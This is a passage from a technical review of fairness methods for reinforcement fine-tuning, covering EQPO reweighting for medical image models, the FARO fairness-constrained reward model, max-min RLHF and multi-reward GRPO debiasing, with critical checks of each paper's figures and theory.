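A second problem affects patient groups for which the model is often wrong. The models wrote ten answers per image. If all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the image provides no training signal. If the model is right 5% of the time on a group's images, the chance that all ten answers are wrong is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so most of that group's images provide no signal. At a success rate of 50%, the chance is 0.1%. The groups with the lowest accuracy can therefore contribute the fewest useful updates, even when they are not small.

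### How EQPO reweights patients

EQPO starts with standard GRPO normalization, which gives each answer a score s. It then assigns the image to a patient group. The labelled groups are women and men, and four age bands (18–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76 or over).

Next, it computes a quantity T for the dataset the image comes from and another for the patient's group within that dataset:

T = √(number of images) × average reward

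Both numbers come from the current batch. The new advantage is

A = s / (T_dataset × T_group)

and a last step divides all the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. Small groups and groups with low accuracy have a small T, so their answers count for more. Because this happens after normalization, GRPO can't cancel it, as it would cancel a larger reward for every answer about a minority patient.

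Suppose a batch has 100 images from group A, with an average reward of 0.8, and 4 from group B, with an average of 0.4. T is 10 × 0.8 = 8 for group A and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for group B. An answer about a patient in group B therefore counts ten times as much as one about a patient in group A. A factor of five comes from group B's smaller size and a factor of two from its lower average reward. If the normalized scores are about equally large in both groups, group B's share of the training signal rises from 4% to 29%.

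Dai and colleagues give an example in which one group outnumbers another 100 to 1 and both have the same average reward. Under GRPO, the minority's share of the signal is 1/101, or 0.99%. Under EQPO, it is

√1 / (√1 + √100) = 1/11 = 9.1%

which is 9.2 times as much, so their arithmetic is right. But a larger share of the signal need not produce a proportional gain in accuracy, because the groups share the same parameters and some of the minority's updates may only help the model memorize a few images. They also argue that the KL penalty would preserve the minority's gains, by stopping later updates from undoing them. They switched the KL penalty off in all their experiments, so this part of the argument is untested.

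The example also leaves out the dataset factor, which can be much more extreme. A batch of 512 images would contain about 407 chest X-rays and, on average, half an ultrasound. If one ultrasound appears, and 200 of the X-rays come from the same patient group, the ultrasound counts √407 × √200 ≈ 285 times as much as each of those X-rays, assuming equal average rewards, so ten answers about a single patient can have a large effect on the whole model. Scaling by dataset comes from *QoQ-Med*, an earlier project with some of the same authors, which gave more weight to rare and difficult kinds of medical data.

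Nor can reweighting rescue the images on which every answer fails. Their scores are zero, and they stay zero after division by any T.

### Finding groups without labels

Many medical datasets don't record age or sex. For these, a variant of EQPO represents each image by the list of rewards that the model's ten answers about it earn (1, 0, 0, 1 and so on). K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups images with similar lists. A rule of thumb sets the number of clusters, up to ten.

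The ten answers are in random order, so the list mostly shows how many were right. The clusters are therefore closer to levels of difficulty than to kinds of patient. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explicitly sorts mathematical reasoning problems by difficulty, into bins that change as the model learns.

Difficulty can still correlate with demographics. In one skin dataset and in the mammograms, the smaller cluster consisted largely of elderly patients, although the algorithm had no access to patients' ages. In the skin dataset, the smaller cluster received an average weight of 2.1, while the larger one received 0.001 and so had almost no influence. Dai and colleagues warn that such clusters might instead reflect the type of scanner or the hospital.

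Another experiment tested whether the clusters matter, using QoQ-Med3-8B, a medical model with 8 billion parameters. The gap in F1 between groups was 0.0924 without clusters, 0.0810 with random clusters and 0.0715 with clusters based on rewards. Random clusters produced more than half of the reduction achieved with reward-based clusters. Either the results are noisy or much of the benefit doesn't depend on finding real groups.

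### Results on three models

The table compares EQPO with plain GRPO. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, it also includes the label-free variant and Group DRO, an older method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The first three gaps are in percentage points. "Parity gap" here means the gap in predictive parity.

| Model and training | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | False-positive gap | F1 gap | Accuracy | F1 |
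|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | 16.63 | 10.38 | 8.47 | 0.0918 | 76.62% | 0.3008 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO | 22.66 | 5.49 | 5.24 | 0.0526 | 78.66% | 0.3020 |
| MedGemma-4B, GRPO | 22.42 | 6.48 | 4.82 | 0.0795 | 80.02% | 0.3123 |
| MedGemma-4B, Group DRO | 16.04 | 7.37 | 4.99 | 0.0871 | 81.19% | 0.3271 |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO | 11.67 | 6.66 | 5.33 | 0.0721 | 81.83% | 0.3218 |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO without labels | 25.15 | 11.56 | 5.69 | 0.1067 | 79.23% | 0.3513 |
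| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 11.39 | 9.09 | 4.61 | 0.0973 | 80.45% | 0.2550 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, EQPO | 16.80 | 5.55 | 4.39 | 0.0452 | 80.75% | 0.2647 |

With labels, EQPO lowered the F1 gap and raised accuracy on all three models. Results on the other measures were mixed. On QoQ-Med3-8B, the equal opportunity gap almost halved, but the parity gap grew by 6 points. On MedGemma, the parity gap fell by almost half, but the equal opportunity and false-positive gaps were slightly larger than under GRPO.

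The paper's abstract combines results from two versions of EQPO in what reads like a description of one model. On MedGemma, the labelled version had a 27.2% smaller parity gap than Group DRO (11.67 against 16.04), but its F1 was only 3% higher than plain GRPO's and slightly lower than Group DRO's. The label-free version improved F1 by 12.49% over GRPO (0.3513 against 0.3123) but had the largest parity gap of any method tested there. On QoQ-Med3-8B, its F1 was lower than GRPO's (0.2944 against 0.3008).

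A developer who wanted equal opportunity and one who wanted predictive parity would reach opposite verdicts on QoQ-Med3-8B. A further test suggests that this isn't just chance. When Dai and colleagues strengthened the reweighting by dividing by the full group size instead of its square root, the equal opportunity gap fell further, to 4.65, and the predictive parity gap rose further, to 29.59.

A likely explanation is that these definitions conflict when illness rates differ. In one of the skin datasets, about 1% of the images from patients aged 26 to 50 show cancer, compared with 11% for patients aged 76 or over. EQPO pushes the model towards equal accuracy, and its formula does not include how often a positive diagnosis is correct.

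### The same answer for every image

The accuracy figures look high beside F1 scores of about 0.3 because Dai and colleagues treat each possible diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question. On a dataset with five diagnoses, choosing the wrong one makes only two of the five answers wrong, so a model that always chose wrongly would still score 60%. F1 is a better guide here because a model gets no credit for a disease it never detects.

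On ISIC-2020, a set of 33,000 skin images labelled benign or malignant, MedGemma trained with EQPO has an average true-positive rate over the two labels of exactly 50% in every patient group. A model gets this result by labelling every image benign, which gets all the benign images right and all the malignant ones wrong. The EQPO-trained model's accuracy is 98.2%, and its equal opportunity gap is zero because it misses every cancer in every group. The model trained with GRPO still caught a few cancers in patients aged 51 to 75.

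The mammogram results show the same pattern. The true-positive rate is 20% for three age bands, as expected from a model that gives the same one of five possible ratings every time. It is 33% for the oldest patients, apparently because only three of the ratings occur among them. Averaged over four training runs, EQPO was more accurate on mammograms than GRPO (86.8% versus 83.8%) because it chose the most common rating, but its F1 was lower (0.161 versus 0.219).

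ISIC-2020 and the mammograms also account for most of EQPO's advantage over GRPO in predictive parity on MedGemma. Averaged over four runs, the parity gap is 20.9 points with GRPO and 13.0 with EQPO. By my breakdown of the dataset tables, these two datasets contribute 5.7 points of that 7.9-point difference.

If a model never makes a particular diagnosis, it produces no false positives for it, and the tables appear to list that diagnosis's error rate as zero. A model that makes fewer kinds of diagnosis therefore looks fairer across patient groups.

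GRPO had this problem too. After GRPO training, Qwen gave the same answer to every image within each of the two datasets. The accuracy reward makes this outcome stable because once all ten answers to a malignant image are "benign", they all get a reward of 0, and neither GRPO nor EQPO has anything to reinforce. A larger reward for detecting a rare disease wouldn't help unless the model sometimes gave the right answer.

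### Who gained and who lost

Dai and colleagues report that F1 improved for 25 of 33 patient groups with MedGemma, and conclude that improving fairness did not make results worse for the majority. But in their detailed tables, F1 improved for 18 groups, fell for 14 and stayed the same for one. The gains were mainly on chest X-rays and smartphone photographs of skin. F1 fell for every group on the mammograms and on HAM10000, another skin dataset.

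On Qwen, the F1 gap narrowed largely because the highest-scoring age group in the smartphone photograph dataset got worse. F1 for these patients, aged 18 to 25, fell from 0.917 under GRPO to 0.364 under EQPO, while the lowest-scoring age band rose from 0.201 to 0.292. The gap between age bands shrank from 0.716 to 0.143, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the improvement in Qwen's overall F1 gap. The youngest group's detection rates are multiples of one-seventh, so it probably had only a few test images, and both of its F1 scores could easily be due to chance.

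Small test groups are a general weakness of these results, because a few different answers can move the gap between groups by several points. The chest X-ray test set has 225 images, split into four age bands, and the brain scans come from only 82 patients.

It is also unclear how many training runs some of the figures are based on. The paper describes its main results as four-run averages, but its separate table of four-run averages gives different numbers for MedGemma and Qwen, and none for QoQ-Med3-8B. In that table, Qwen's parity gap is 17.9 under GRPO and 15.4 under EQPO, whereas in the main results GRPO has the lower gap. GRPO's figure in the table has a standard deviation of 9.2 between runs, so neither result is strong evidence of a difference between the methods. EQPO's parity gap on MedGemma is still lower across the four runs, though the problem with constant answers applies here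 too.

In a small experiment, Dai and colleagues trained QoQ-Med3-8B for 50 steps with a two-term reward, adding an AI judge's score for the quality of the model's reasoning. EQPO did better on 10 of 11 measures than a version of GRPO that sampled minority patients more often. The exception was again predictive parity. EQPO's equal opportunity gap was 6.01, compared with 7.58 for GRPO. EQPO can therefore work with a combined reward, but 50 steps are too few to show whether the advantage lasts.

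### Does fairness cost accuracy?

EQPO's results are some evidence against the view that narrowing a group gap must lower average accuracy. On all three models, the labelled version had a smaller F1 gap than GRPO and an average F1 at least as high. But these results don't rule out a trade-off. GRPO may have ended well short of the Pareto front, in which case a better training method could improve both objectives, and a trade-off would appear only closer to the front.

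Stronger reweighting for fairness may have reduced performance, depending on which measure one trusts. Dividing by the full group size instead of its square root raised QoQ-Med3-8B's accuracy to 79.4% but lowered its F1 from 0.302 to 0.272.

Studies of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers instead of earning rewards, also report narrower gaps without a loss of performance. *FairMed-VLM* combined several changes to training, which raised average accuracy on six medical imaging tests from 73.1% to 78.3% and cut the demographic parity gap from 14.2% to 6.2%. The accuracy gain is encouraging, but demographic parity is a doubtful goal for diagnosis. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gaps and better overall results in writing chest X-ray reports and answering questions about skin images.

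A small accuracy gap can also come from a model that has learned very little, because random guessing is equally accurate on average for every group. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) reweighted ethnic groups and reduced the largest accuracy gap to 1.17 points, from 3.95 before training and 3.80 with ordinary fine-tuning. However, accuracy was only 53.15%, compared with 50.15% for the untrained model, which was close to guessing.

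Fine-tuning may even create gaps between patient groups. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* compared supervised fine-tuning with prompting, which gave a model instructions and up to 16 examples, for finding disparaging language in patients' records. The fine-tuned models' true-positive rates differed by an average of 7.7 points between age groups and 4.6 between racial groups, while no average gap exceeded 1.6 points for the prompted models.

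### Evidence from other medical models

No independent team appears to have tested EQPO, and its own tests cover only age and sex. They omit skin colour, an obvious gap given that the method was trained on three sets of skin images. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested a different skin-disease model on six skin types and reports fairly even performance, but that result is not evidence about EQPO's reweighting.

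The closest independent evidence on reinforcement fine-tuning comes from infertility care, where the groups are types of treatment. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning and two other methods, using models trained on 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. GRPO had the best average scores on the automatic tests, but it lowered F1 for the 18% of patients who needed sperm injected directly into the egg.

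Rarity alone doesn't explain the decline. GRPO improved F1 for patients who needed genetic testing of embryos, an even smaller group at 11%. The researchers had also included extra examples of rare and confusing cases. They point out that information about male infertility was mostly in free-text notes, which would make sperm injection harder to recommend correctly. If so, giving these patients more weight would help only as far as the model could learn to use the notes.

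The study also had two specialists compare answers to 100 cases without knowing their source. They chose the supervised model's answer as the best 51% of the time, GRPO's 26% and the original doctor's plan 23%, a difference the automatic scores did not show. This result is tentative because agreement between the specialists was marginal. Still, measuring group gaps only by correct labels would not detect any difference in how well the model explains its advice to different patients.

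Gaps measured on one hospital's data may also not apply at another. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025), GRPO restored a chest X-ray model's performance on CheXpert, the Stanford collection that dominates EQPO's training data. On X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, which are labelled by a different method, the model's average F1 fell from 0.299 to 0.243, no better than before any fine-tuning. EQPO's test images all come from the same datasets as its training images.

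## Fairness constraints on the reward model

EQPO could leave the reward unchanged because whether a diagnosis is correct doesn't depend on the patient's group. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the gap between groups may be in the reward itself. A reward model that learns mostly from one group's comparisons will predict that group's choices best, and fine-tuning will then push the policy towards what that group prefers. In February 2026, Choi and colleagues at MIT and in Munich proposed FARO, a method that limits this gap while training the reward model.

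### How skewed comparisons shape the reward

Imagine that three-quarters of the annotators choose a blunt answer over a tactful one 80% of the time, and the other quarter choose it only 20% of the time. In the pooled data, the blunt answer wins

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

of comparisons. A reward model that fits these data gives it a lead of ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 points, so training favours bluntness for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model must miss a group's own preferences by at least an amount proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data. The amount also grows with how unusual the group's preferences are. In their tests, accuracy for one group fell from 70% to 49% as soon as the other group was twice as large.

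Published reward models show such differences too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) turned the scores of seven open reward models into opinions on survey questions and compared them with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. Overall agreement with people depended mainly on which model was used, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order (average rank correlation 0.67). Their rankings agreed strongly for income groups (0.91) and weakly for ethnic groups (0.3). The models best matched Southerners with less formal education.

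*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that each of eight reward models gave significantly different average scores to published abstracts from eight academic fields. This is weaker evidence, because the abstracts may differ in quality and GRPO would cancel a bonus for economics prompts anyway. Training depends instead on whether the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt the way the group would.

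Telling the reward model who the user is may not be enough for it to predict rare preferences well. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested three personalized reward models on DSP, a set of comparisons with common and rare preference styles. Two of them predicted common preferences 77% and 78% of the time, but rare ones only 31% and 34% of the time, about as badly as an ordinary reward model. The third predicted common preferences 78% of the time and rare ones 70% of the time.

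### A limit on the gap between groups

FARO needs comparisons labelled with a group, such as the annotator's sex. For each comparison, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the annotator actually preferred. Averaging p over group i's comparisons gives qᵢ, which measures how well the model predicts that group. FARO then solves

minimize the average of −ln p, subject to |q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γᵢ for every other group i

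The first part is the usual training loss for a reward model, and γᵢ is the tolerance. Comparing every group with one reference group requires fewer limits than comparing every pair. For example, three genders and three employment statuses make nine combined groups, which need 8 limits instead of 36. However, two groups can each be within 0.05 of the reference group and still be 0.10 apart.

To enforce the limits, FARO attaches a multiplier λ to each and solves

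minimize over reward models the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of: average of −ln p + sum of (λ × excess over the limit)

FARO starts the multipliers at zero and raises or lowers them after each round of reward-model training, much as Safe RLHF adjusts its weight on harm. FARO also caps the multipliers, so a limit can stay violated if the largest permitted penalty is too weak.

Choi and colleagues call this version demographic parity, but it is closer to equal accuracy because p always refers to the answer the annotator preferred. A second version, which they call equalized odds, compares the groups' average p separately for comparisons the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Accuracy can still differ between groups. If p averages 0.8 on right predictions and 0.3 on wrong ones in both groups, the limit holds even when the model is right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. The third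 version, which they call counterfactual fairness, is measured within bands such as age.

FARO uses average probabilities because a count of correct rankings provides no useful gradient for training. The gap in these averages can be smaller than the gap in correct rankings, although Choi and colleagues state that it is an upper bound. If p is 0.51 on all of one group's comparisons and 0.49 on all of another's, the averages differ by 0.02, but the model ranks every pair correctly for the first group and none for the second.

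A further difficulty arises when groups want opposite things. In the example of blunt and tactful answers, let b be the model's probability that the blunt answer wins. Then

q for the majority = 0.2 + 0.6b

q for the minority = 0.8 − 0.6b

At b = 0.65 these are 0.59 and 0.41. They are equal only at b = 0.5, where the model has no preference. With a tolerance of 0.06, b can be at most 0.55, which lowers the majority's figure to 0.53 and shrinks the blunt answer's lead from 0.62 points to 0.20. If this were the only kind of prompt, FARO would achieve fairness by weakening the reward model's preference on the disputed question. A reward model that also takes the group as an input, which the paper allows, could learn both preferences, but someone would have to supply the group label.

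Under GRPO, the smaller lead may not help the minority, because leads of 0.20 and 0.62 produce the same advantages if the rollouts differ only in bluntness.

### What the theory guarantees

Choi and colleagues prove three main results, about the reward model, the policy's drift, and the link between them. The first says that, with high probability, the reward model exceeds its tolerances by at most

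optimization error + a term that shrinks as 1/√T + a term that shrinks as 1/√n

where T is the number of rounds of multiplier updates and n is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. A group with 100 comparisons therefore has ten times the statistical uncertainty of one with 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for the groups with the least data. The proof also averages the reward models from all the rounds and relies on convexity, a property that neural networks lack.

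The second result limits how unfair the policy can become:

group gap of the policy ≤ group gap of the starting model + √(2 × KL)

The added term comes from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the probability of any event can change by at most √(KL/2). Two groups' rates can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them can change by twice that amount. With the KL divergence measured in nats (using natural logarithms), the added term is 0.20 at a divergence of 0.02, 0.45 at 0.1, and 1 at 0.5. A gap between two rates can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing at divergences of 0.5 nats or more.

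That is a small divergence for a language model. A policy that always gives an answer the starting model gave 60% of the time has moved 0.51 nats on that prompt. Picking the best of ten sampled answers, as Choi and colleagues do in one of their tests, moves the distribution by about ln 10 − 0.9 = 1.4 nats if ties are rare. The bound therefore stops working under aggressive fine-tuning, although the paper argues that even then fairness can't worsen arbitrarily. The bound also applies equally to a fair and an unfair reward, so it supports a strong KL penalty, not FARO.

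The bound can also fail for small groups, because it uses the divergence averaged over all prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts come from one group, and that the policy changes only on those, by 2 nats. The average divergence is then 0.02 nats, so the bound allows the gap between groups to grow by at most 20 points. But a divergence of 2 nats is enough to raise an answer's frequency from 13.5% to 100%. If both groups started at 13.5%, the gap could grow from 0 to 86.5 points. A valid bound would need to use the divergence within each group.

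The third result matters most for FARO. It says that a policy trained on the fair reward has a group gap no larger than one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small slack. The proof in the appendix starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem:

π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β)

A larger reward lead for an answer therefore makes that answer more likely relative to the others. The next step in the proof is the claim that a smaller gap in the reward model must produce a smaller gap in the policy. This claim is not derived, and a small example shows that it can fail.

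Let each prompt have two possible answers, one of which the user's group prefers, and set β = 1. The starting model gives group A its preferred answer half the time and group B only a fifth of the time:

| | Starting model | Policy with equal leads (1 and 1) | Policy with unequal leads (0.5 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| Group B | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Gap | 30 points | 33 points | 3 points |

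The reward with equal leads is perfectly fair by FARO's measure. The other reward predicts group B's preferences far better than group A's (88% against 62%), yet it produces the fairer policy because its bias happens to offset the starting model's. So the theorem needs an extra assumption, for instance that the starting model already treats the groups alike. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and that a gap measured on the annotators' comparisons carries over to the answers the policy writes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether FARO makes a policy fairer.

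### Tests on three small models

Choi and colleagues first tried FARO on a simpler task, predicting employment from American census data. It reduced the demographic parity gap from 3.7 points to 0.7 and left accuracy about the same (88.9%, compared with 87.7% for an unconstrained model). The equalized odds gap stayed at 11 points unless they constrained it directly, which reduced it to 7. This is the clearest test of the constraint because it includes an otherwise similar model without one.

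For language models, they trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots that includes each person's preferences and demographic details. They started from Gemma-2-2B, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In an example that Elle reproduces, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. This version is ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds that the Christian man confessed.

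| Model | Constraint | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 63.91% | 14.73 | 83.20% |
| | Demographic parity | 63.20% | 6.81 | 83.93% |
| | Equalized odds | 63.72% | 12.96 | 82.71% |
| | Counterfactual | 62.86% | 10.55 | 83.10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 42.14% | 11.91 | 71.92% |
| | Demographic parity | 46.55% | 9.15 | 71.99% |
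| | Equalized odds | 44.01% | 10.86 | 70.05% |
| | Counterfactual | 45.92% | 9.01 | 71.73% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | None | 58.97% | 11.44 | 74.14% |
| | Demographic parity | 59.18% | 9.11 | 75.11% |
| | Equalized odds | 57.66% | 10.87 | 74.06% |
| | Counterfactual | 58.91% | 8.04 | 73.12% |

All nine constrained models had lower bias on ambiguous questions, and accuracy changed little except on Phi-3-Mini, where it rose. The largest drop in bias, from 14.73 to 6.81, was on Gemma under demographic parity. Equalized odds helped least on every model.

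The paper illustrates these results with examples in which FARO makes Gemma decline to guess. Overall, though, Gemma guessed slightly more often on ambiguous questions than before, since declining is always the correct answer to them and its accuracy fell slightly. The bias score improved because the errors were more evenly split between answers that follow the stereotype and answers that go against it. BBQ's standard bias score is the share of the first kind minus the share of the second. On that definition, stereotyped answers fell from about 25% to 22%, and answers against the stereotype rose from 11% to 15%.

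The results also don't show that the constraint caused the whole improvement. The rows without a constraint are the original language models, not reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint, so training on PRISM might have lowered the bias by itself. For Gemma, the researchers used previously reported baseline scores and did not reproduce them. It is unclear why the constraint should reduce bias on BBQ. The groups in PRISM are the people who state preferences, while BBQ tests for stereotypes about the people described in its questions. Learning to predict women's and men's preferences equally well doesn't by itself teach a model not to assume that the Muslim in a question planted the bomb.

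A second test used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many kinds of people. The language model wrote ten answers, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity. With FARO, Gemma's picked answers were 0.19 to 0.46 times as toxic as ordinary ones, depending on the constraint. The table lists 0.71 for Gemma without FARO, presumably from picking with an unconstrained score. FARO had little effect on the other two models, with ratios between 0.91 and 1.00. Equalized odds, the weakest constraint on BBQ, gave the lowest ratios for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini.

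In both tests, the reward model either chose among fixed options or picked from finished answers. Neither test updated a policy by reinforcement fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the improvement would remain after such training. Choi and colleagues also plot accuracy against fairness for different values of β and recommend 0.03 to 0.1, but they don't describe any reinforcement training run that produced the plot.

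Correcting a reward model's biases can also reduce those biases in the policy trained with it. In *BiasReducer* (2026), GRPO with an edited reward model made two small policies less wordy and less sycophantic than GRPO with the original, while preserving the quality of their answers. However, this result may not extend to fairness between groups of people, because wordiness and sycophancy vary among answers to the same prompt, unlike a gap between groups.

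### Training for the worst-off group

The max-min approach of Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) instead gives each group its own reward model and trains the policy for whichever group is worst served. It can find the groups without labels by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeating. In experiments with two simulated groups, the method placed every annotator in the right group after four rounds.

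In principle, max-min training could greatly lower the majority's score. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, while another scores 0.55 and 0.51. Max-min training selects the second. If the majority is 90% of users, the average score falls from 0.86 to 0.55, while the minority's score rises by only 0.01.

The measured harm to the majority was much smaller. Chakraborty and colleagues compared max-min training with a single reward model on three pairs of groups, with the majority two, six or ten times as large as the minority. In these nine comparisons, the majority's win rate against the starting model was higher with max-min training six times and lower three times, never by more than 1.1 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences this small are within the noise. The groups also differed in style preferences that one answer can often satisfy together.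 In a smaller experiment, for example, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns that training for the worst-off group often lowers average performance, and offers a compromise:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × loss of the worst-off group

Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives worst-group training. With the scores in the example above, the first policy would score higher under this kind of mixture unless χ were above about 0.97.

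Giving rare preferences more weight when training a reward model can lower its accuracy on common ones. On DSP, a reweighted model reached 72.7% accuracy on rare preferences, but its accuracy on common preferences was 76.4%, compared with 78.8% for an ordinary reward model. Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this loss by training a specialist for each group and then teaching one model to reproduce each specialist's reward differences on its own group's comparisons. That model reached 74.5% on rare preferences and 78.7% on common ones. On their other dataset, even simple reweighting improved accuracy for both groups.

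Max-min training has a different weakness when the worst-off group is small, because that group's reward model has few comparisons to learn from and the policy may exploit the model's errors. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. They propose having the groups' reward models share a layer, so that the minority's model can learn common preferences from everyone's data. In a film-review task where the minority made up 1% of the data, the shared layer raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 under perfect knowledge of its preferences. In a mathematics task, the shared layer helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but lowered its score at 15% and 20%.

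If nobody knows which group each annotator belongs to, collecting more data with one comparison per annotator may not help. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. Half the people prefer each answer, so the pooled votes are tied. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes proofs that such data can't identify the egalitarian choice, even under quite restrictive assumptions. Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can supply the missing information in some models.

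A low score may also mean only that a group is hard to please. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore compare each group with the best that a single fixed policy could do for that group:

distortion = group's benefit under its own best fixed policy / group's benefit under the actual policy

A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under its own best fixed policy. Their method can give different answers to different groups, even when the groups overlap, so helping one group need not hurt another. In a test with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that used the same distribution for everyone. The single distribution raised average benefit over random choice but made several groups worse off. With a language model's ratings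 of six answers to one question, the figures were 1.07 and 1.36.

These tests involved choosing from a short list, not fine-tuning a language model. The method also requires the user's group memberships for every answer, whereas FARO and max-min training can use group labels during training and then serve everyone with the same policy.

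## Rewards for unbiased and consistent answers

FARO builds fairness into the reward model. A developer can instead add a separate reward term that favors unprejudiced answers, or answers that stay the same when the wording or the user's sex changes. Some of these scores differ among rollouts for the same prompt, so GRPO can use them directly.

### A classifier that pays for neutral answers

Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, targeted prejudices common in China, such as stereotypes about people from certain regions, ethnic groups or occupations. They had chatbots write 3,000 to 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in English, labelled each one neutral or discriminatory, and trained a small classifier on the labels. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with GRPO, using four answers per prompt. The fairness term is the classifier's probability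 that an answer is neutral. Five other terms make up a score for form:

form = 0.30 × relevance + 0.25 × length + 0.20 × not copying the prompt + 0.15 × fluency + 0.10 × not repeating itself

The reward is a weighted average of fairness and form. The weight on fairness is set to 33% for the first three-tenths of training, 50% for the middle and 64% for the last three-tenths. During training, the fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and relevance from 0.81 to 0.84, while fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87.

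The classifier that supplied the reward almost certainly produced the fairness score as well. The paper defines no other measure of fairness, calls the classifier a fairness evaluator in its conclusion, and uses no outside test such as BBQ. The rise from 0.74 to 0.93 therefore shows that GRPO found answers this classifier scores highly. Some of them are probably less prejudiced, but others may have little content or express prejudice politely enough that the classifier misses it. The classifier was right on 99.7% of its validation examples, but it may be less accurate on the policy's answers. Such a high figure suggests that the chatbot-written examples were easy to tell apart, and the policy could write answers unlike any of them. Human readers, or a second classifier trained on different data, would have been a better test.

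Even a perfect classifier of this kind would miss some unfairness, because it scores one answer at a time. The model might write a warm reference letter for an applicant from one province and a short, polite one for an equally good applicant from another. Neither letter contains any prejudice, so both get the highest score.

The schedule's weights are also a poor measure of how much fairness influenced training. A confident classifier gives scores near 0 or 1, so if half the rollouts are neutral, the fairness term has a standard deviation of about 0.5. An average of five form scores might have one of only 0.1. Fairness would then have 2.5 times the influence of form even in the first phase, when its weight is half as large. Deng and Ji report no run with fixed weights, so we don't know whether the schedule helped. They also multiplied every reward by a random factor close to 1. Once all four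 answers score about the same, this noise can exceed the real differences between them.

*BiasGRPO* (2026) argues that GRPO suits bias reduction better than PPO because its rewards are steadier. The standard deviation of GRPO's rewards averaged 0.067 during training, compared with 0.143 under PPO. This is weak evidence, because the standard deviation also shrinks when a model's answers become more alike, whether or not they are less biased.

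### The data mix as a weight

A developer can also leave the reward alone and change the questions. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairReason*, mixed questions about social stereotypes with reasoning problems and kept the total amount of training data fixed. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO:

| Share of bias questions | BBQ | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
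| 0% | 82% | 71.0% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 83% | 67.0% | 41.5% |
| 10% | 84% | 63.0% | 40.0% |
| 20% | 87% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| 40% | 86% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| 100% | 88% | 52.0% | 31.0% |

Pan and colleagues recommend training on about one bias question for every four reasoning problems. According to their abstract, this mix cuts stereotype scores by 10% and keeps 88% of the original reasoning accuracy. The reasoning figure is right. With bias questions at 20% of the mix, the model kept 87% of its MATH score and 90% of its AIME score, relative to training on reasoning alone. The stereotype figure doesn't match the table, where the BBQ score rises from 82% to 87%, a relative gain of 6%. The closest match is a rise from 79% to 87% in the paper's comparison of training methods, but that is a gain in accuracy on ambiguous questions, not a fall in stereotyping. Keeping 88% of reasoning accuracy also sounds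 better than it is, because the model lost 9.5 points on MATH to gain 5 on BBQ.

The mix works as a weight because training maximizes the average reward over all prompts. If m is the share of bias questions, that average is

(1 − m) × average reward on reasoning + m × average reward on bias questions

which has the same form as a weighted sum. GRPO would cancel a tripled reward for every bias question, but tripling the number of bias questions triples the number of updates they produce.

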